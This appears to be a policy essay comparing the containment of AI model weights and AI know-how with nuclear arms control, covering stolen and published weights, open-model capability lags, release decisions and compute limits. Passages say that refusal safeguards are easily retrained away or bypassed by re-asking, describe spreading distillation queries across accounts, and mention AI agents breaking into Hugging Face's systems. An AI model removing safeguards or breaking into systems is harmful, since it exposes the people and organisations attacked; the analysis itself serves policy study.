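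Stolen weights are harder to notice than stolen plutonium because the original file stays on the server, whereas missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. The developer has to detect the copying, perhaps from an unusual amount of outgoing data. In 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte a second, a file the size of K3 would take 18 days to copy.

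If a thief keeps the weights private, the authorities might recover every copy by acting quickly, but they could not be sure that they had. A thief can also publish the weights. In March 2023, somebody put the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public file-sharing network, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the file stayed in circulation.

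### How far open models lag behind

How much a release matters depends partly on how good the model is. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses an index that combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published that April, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, according to Epoch AI. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap, so the lag is not precise to the month.

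On a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, was 3.4 months behind the first closed model to do equally well. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60, so this lag does not mean that Z.ai would catch up with the leader in another 3.4 months.

For misuse, particular skills matter more than average performance. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and found that it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, from the easiest tasks to those that need an expert. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI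 had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success in them does not show that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adapt its set-up to get the most out of them.

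A few weeks later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. They found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the best open model for cyber tasks when it was released. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch's separate cyber index, six to seven months behind.

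| Test | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index used by yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| General index, Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The tests suggest that open models are further behind the leading models in cybersecurity than in general ability. Some of the difference may be because developers can test a model on public general benchmarks as often as they like while building it, which may make its general ability look closer to the leaders' than it is.

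Open developers have narrowed the gap with surprisingly little computing power. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about what 680 H100s could do in 100 days under the chip assumptions used earlier. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took about 86 times as many operations. The Grok 4 figure is speculative, and an open developer can save effort by training on closed models' answers. Still, inspectors who looked only for training runs the size of Grok 4's would have missed a model that was about as good.

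### Safeguards in published weights

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests by adjusting their weights, but anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse. The safeguards on the models it tested barely hindered its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally refused a task, and AISI simply asked again. K3's safeguards did not block the offensive tasks in the joint test.

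Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has little dangerous knowledge to recover. In 2025 researchers from AISI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text they used to train fairly small models. The models did about as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million words and word fragments of the missing material, far more than earlier methods had withstood.

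Filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Filtering also suits biology better than cybersecurity, because finding and fixing software flaws takes much the same knowledge as exploiting them. And enough retraining would presumably teach the model what the developer had left out. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't give the developer any control over the copies.

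### Is a release an irreversibility point?

Publishing model weights is irreversible by the definition used for plutonium. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, nobody can show that all the copies are gone, even if the developer and every government want them gone. The Soviet plutonium stock took years to reach that stage, but a popular model can reach it within hours of publication. The developer also chooses when to publish, and a developer that waits can still publish later, but it cannot undo a release made too early.

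The objections mostly concern how much this matters.

Whether age makes a published model safe depends on the threat. A model that led the field in 2023 gives an attacker little advantage today, but it has not become less capable, and capable models become easier to run. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best closed models within a year. Companies can repair the software flaws that a 2026 model can find, which makes the model less useful to attackers. A model that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen would remain dangerous until countries had better defences against the disease.

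**Published weights also help defenders.** Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risks, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

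Epoch's October experiment with Firefox supports Papadatos. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had found these flaws first and the developers had published the fixes, but users were still exposed until the update arrived.

The lag gives defenders some time to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had measured. If open models followed four to seven months later, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI warns that its results are not a forecast, and K3 was still well short of that level in the joint test.

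A government or company that wanted to run thousands of copies of K3 would need a data centre, which would be visible, but one copy needs only one server, which uses roughly as much electricity as a dozen homes. A criminal could also rent the computing power. AISI estimates that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open models on servers that did not belong to their developers, so Z.ai and DeepSeek could not have cut off access.

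A new release adds little risk if it helps people do something they can already do with a search engine or an older open model. Judging a single release by its added risk is reasonable, and it stops critics from blaming a model for information available in any library. But small additions accumulate over many releases. Epoch's index gives the following scores for five open models, each an advance on the one before.

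| Model | Published | Score | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

No release improved on the previous one by more than the margin of error, so each developer could have argued that its model added almost nothing to what was already available. Together the gains come to 5.8 points in nine months, about 70 per cent of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A government that judged every release against the previous one might never find a reason to object. It would do better to compare each model with what people could do at some fixed date.

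### Why developers publish

AISI calls the risk of misuse irreversible but also says that open models bring real benefits. A hospital or law firm can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to the developer. Users can adapt the model to their work and rely on it indefinitely, because the developer cannot change or withdraw it later. This permanence is also the main danger, since nobody can recall a model that is being misused.

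Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, such as studying what happens inside a model, and one of AISI's teams uses open models for this. Supporters also argue that open models keep prices down and prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI. AISI's figures are consistent with the price claim. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

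A developer could provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, for example by giving selected researchers access to them on its own servers. But independence from the developer requires publication, because the user must have a copy that the developer cannot reach.

### Release decisions in late 2026

Many companies compromise by publishing a weaker model and keeping their strongest one closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it started selling access to GPT-5, which scores nine points higher on Epoch's index. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed. Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models but offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a hosted service. Meta, once the best-known publisher of large models, kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026. Moonshot, by contrast, published K3, which it called its most capable model to date.

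Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to find out how dangerous others could make it. It concluded that even these copies fell short of its threshold for high risk. This test is sensible because the developer can still decide against release. But it covers only the methods known at the time, and users can apply better ones to the same weights for years after release.

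Licences give developers little control after release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 required companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. A large company will probably comply to avoid being sued, but the threat of a lawsuit will not deter somebody planning a crime.

Governments have done little to restrict releases. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to publish weights. The White House later set up a voluntary review of the cyber risks of some closed models, but according to The Next Web, it did not cover open ones. Review before release matters most for open models, since a company can still withdraw a closed model if the review comes too late.

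The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for models that pose a "systemic risk", including open models. It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch's estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 are all about half that. The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of a closed model can comply in minutes. Moonshot AI could take down its page for *Kimi K3*, but another Hugging Face user already has a copy in storage, split into 96 files.

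### How weights differ from bombs

A hundred hidden bombs are much more dangerous than one, because each bomb works only once and its owner cannot copy it. The number of hidden weight files hardly matters, because one file can supply any number of computers. Hardware limits how many copies of the model the owner can run. If one copy of K3 needs 20 H100s, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025 could run about 33,000 copies at once. Chip controls can therefore still limit how widely people use a model after its weights are public, although they cannot stop people from running a few copies.

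In 1955 each side feared that it would disarm while the other secretly kept its bombs. Publishing model weights does not create that fear, because both sides have the file and know that the other has it. Stolen weights are closer to the nuclear case, since a government could secretly hold a model that its rivals believed was safe on a company's servers. So are closed models that a government promises to delete, because it could keep a copy on a pocket-sized drive, which is far easier to hide than a plutonium core and emits no radiation.

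Better instruments could have reduced the uncertainty about plutonium stockpiles, but no instrument would help with published model weights, because there is no total to measure and anyone with one remaining copy can make any number more.

Governments could still control new releases and leave the old ones alone, as Washington proposed to do with plutonium in 1956. But users can retrain published weights, connect them to new tools and run them on cheaper chips, so a government that banned all further releases tomorrow would still face better versions of K3 next year.

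## Know-how that outlasts the equipment

If a government destroyed every AI chip and every copy of a model's weights, the people who had trained the model could still train another once they had new equipment. Baruch's plan of 1946 had the same gap, because bomb designers would have kept their knowledge. Most writers on nuclear strategy have concluded that nobody can uninvent the bomb. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disagrees, arguing that bomb design depends partly on skills that people learn by practice and lose when they stop.

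### Skills that designers cannot write down

Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, has never been fully put into words, and people pass it on by working together. If weapons design stopped for about two generations, a new team might have all the old drawings and still have to reinvent much of the work.

The longer version of the argument, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan had room for 43 people, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and making detonators fire at the same instant.

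MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25 per cent of the measured size of the explosion. New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew and gave up.

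### Countries that had to relearn

If drawings were enough, countries that obtained them should have built bombs much faster than the United States did. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Help from earlier programmes | Start | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | Detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
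| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | No known help with design | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | Soviet training and some data on implosion | 1955 | 1964 | 9 |

The Soviet team tried to copy the Nagasaki bomb from documents supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, said his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments.

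Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the parts of the bomb should look like but often did not know how to make them. Nobody in the group could make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

Later programmes could buy much better equipment. Iraq acquired furnaces, high-speed cameras and weapons-related software, but after about 15 years it still had no final bomb design by 1991. MacKenzie blames a shortage of skilled staff, though Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

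### How much the lost skill matters

The dates are weaker evidence than they look, because all five countries also had to make their own fissile material. MacKenzie accepts that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The interviews have a weakness too, since many designers opposed a nuclear test ban and had a reason to emphasise the judgement they gained from testing. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that this judgement mattered.

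Other countries' first nuclear tests all seem to have worked. The first three tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed or disappointed, even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, while the Soviet Union and Britain started from one that worked. This suggests simple bombs leave more room for error.

Beginners can also learn a lot about bomb design from public information. In the 1960s Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they produced a credible design, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. However, they did not have to build it, and building caused most of the trouble in the national programmes.

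A better test of lost skill is Fogbank, a secret material in some American warheads. In the early 1990s the US government decided to stop making it and dismantle the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which now maintains the warheads, later had to restart production from scratch. Congress's audit office found that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the expert staff had left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reports that the agency denied losing the knowledge but admitted that the departures had made the job harder. The Center attributes the $69 million in added costs to bad management. By spring 2008 the agency was making Fogbank again.

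Losing tacit skill therefore delays a rebuilding effort but does not prevent it. A team that resumes the work already knows that the bomb is possible, and it can recruit from the nuclear power industry and from firms that work with explosives. MacKenzie values the delay because other countries might detect the effort in time. But neither inspectors nor the country itself can prove that the skill has been lost.

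### Four kinds of AI know-how

| Know-how | How it spreads | Can anyone contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and code | Copying | Not after publication |
| Unpublished company methods | Departing staff, theft, rediscovery | For a while |
| Skills of staff | Working together, recruitment | Partly, and they fade without practice |
| Abilities copied from a model's answers | Questioning the model | Only by restricting access |

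Published papers and code are as hard to take back as published model weights, because readers would keep their copies even if a government stopped new publications.

Company methods are easier to protect, but a rival can rediscover a method once it knows it exists. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the training method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its training method. Britain's first nuclear test had similarly encouraged France by showing that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb.

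Engineers' skills are the closest equivalent to the bomb designers' judgement. Engineers learn from experience which results from small experiments will hold in a large training run, and why a run has gone wrong several weeks in. They need many chips to practise on, so a long ban on large runs would probably erode these skills, as a nuclear test ban erodes those of weapons designers. Until those skills fade, another company or government could hire the engineers.

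Developers can also copy an ability without learning the original method. In distillation, they collect one model's answers and train another model to produce similar ones. In March 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $600. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such copies imitated the original's style better than its knowledge. But in January 2025 DeepSeek made smaller models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own reasoning model.

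A company can limit distillation by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding its model's reasoning, but it cannot hide the answers, because customers pay for them. If somebody spread 800,000 questions over 1,000 accounts and 100 days, there would be only eight questions per account each day, which looks like ordinary use.

### How quickly a chip limit loses its effect

Better algorithms and training data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the need falls by a factor *f* each year, a training run that takes *C* operations today will take this many after *t* years:

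C/fᵗ

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard of image recognition halved about every 16 months, so *f* was about 1.7. Estimates of *f* for recent language models are much higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's ability, *A*, depends on its training operations, *F*, as follows:

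A = k ln F + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more computing power and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes trained in the same way. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain, *f*, is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Their estimate of *k* comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave very different results, so *f* could be anywhere from 1 to 50. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

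The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, published a higher estimate the same month. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls. One way of averaging the data gives a 60-fold reduction per year, and another gives 16-fold. The author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold.

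In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader called the estimate too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that altering some statistical assumptions could change such estimates almost tenfold.

The table applies these figures to a training run the size of Grok 4's, which would take 100 days on about 58,500 H100 chips. The last column shows when a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, would be enough to match Grok 4.

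| Yearly factor | Source | H100s after 1 year | H100s after 2 years | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Earlier estimate for 2012–2023 | 19,500 | 6,500 | 5.7 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, leading models | 9,800 | 1,600 | 3.5 |
| 9 | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 6,500 | 720 | 2.8 |
| 20 | MIRI, forecast | 2,900 | 150 | 2.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, higher average | 980 | 16 | 1.5 |

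The last column would read nine years or 14 months at the ends of MIRI's range. The limit would hold indefinitely at the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range. These projections also assume that progress is equally fast for small and large runs, which Ho and colleagues had too little data to test.

To keep blocking the same capability, governments would have to divide the limit by *f* every year. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 117 H100s 100 days. Three years later, no inspector could enforce the equivalent limit, which would be one H100 running for about 54 days if *f* is 6, or for about a day and a half if *f* is 20.

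A fixed limit would still slow the most advanced developers. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if computing power stayed constant, so progress would continue at a little over half its previous speed. It might slow further, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms.

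Scher and colleagues would restrict research on algorithms for this reason. Their inspectors would have to police ideas as well as equipment, and a small team can develop an idea on a few chips.

### AI systems that do research

MacKenzie wrote in the 1990s that tacit knowledge was a major barrier to putting human expertise into machines. Programmers then usually had to write an expert's knowledge down as rules. Current models learn from examples, so they could pick up some skills that no expert has managed to explain, perhaps from records of researchers' code and failed experiments. If a model learned to do AI research this way, its weights would contain the skill, and a thief could copy them in hours. A new engineer takes years to learn the same skill. The copied skill also would not fade when the staff retired.

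Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes the argument further. Automated researchers could improve the software they run on, and the improved versions could do the next round of research faster. If each round sped up the next, AI could become extremely powerful without more chips, and limits on hardware would not stop it. The argument is theoretical, and it fails if improvements get harder to find too quickly, or if the research needs more experiments than the existing chips can run.

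In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the agents. Much better agents have appeared since, so the experts' advantage on such problems has probably shrunk or disappeared. But METR chose the problems and scored the solutions automatically, so the test did not show whether an agent could decide what was worth studying, which is a large part of an experienced researcher's skill.

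If automated research were already speeding up AI development, the pace of improvement should have risen. Ho and colleagues found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, which is too early for AI agents to be a likely cause. In simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations where the pace stayed the same.
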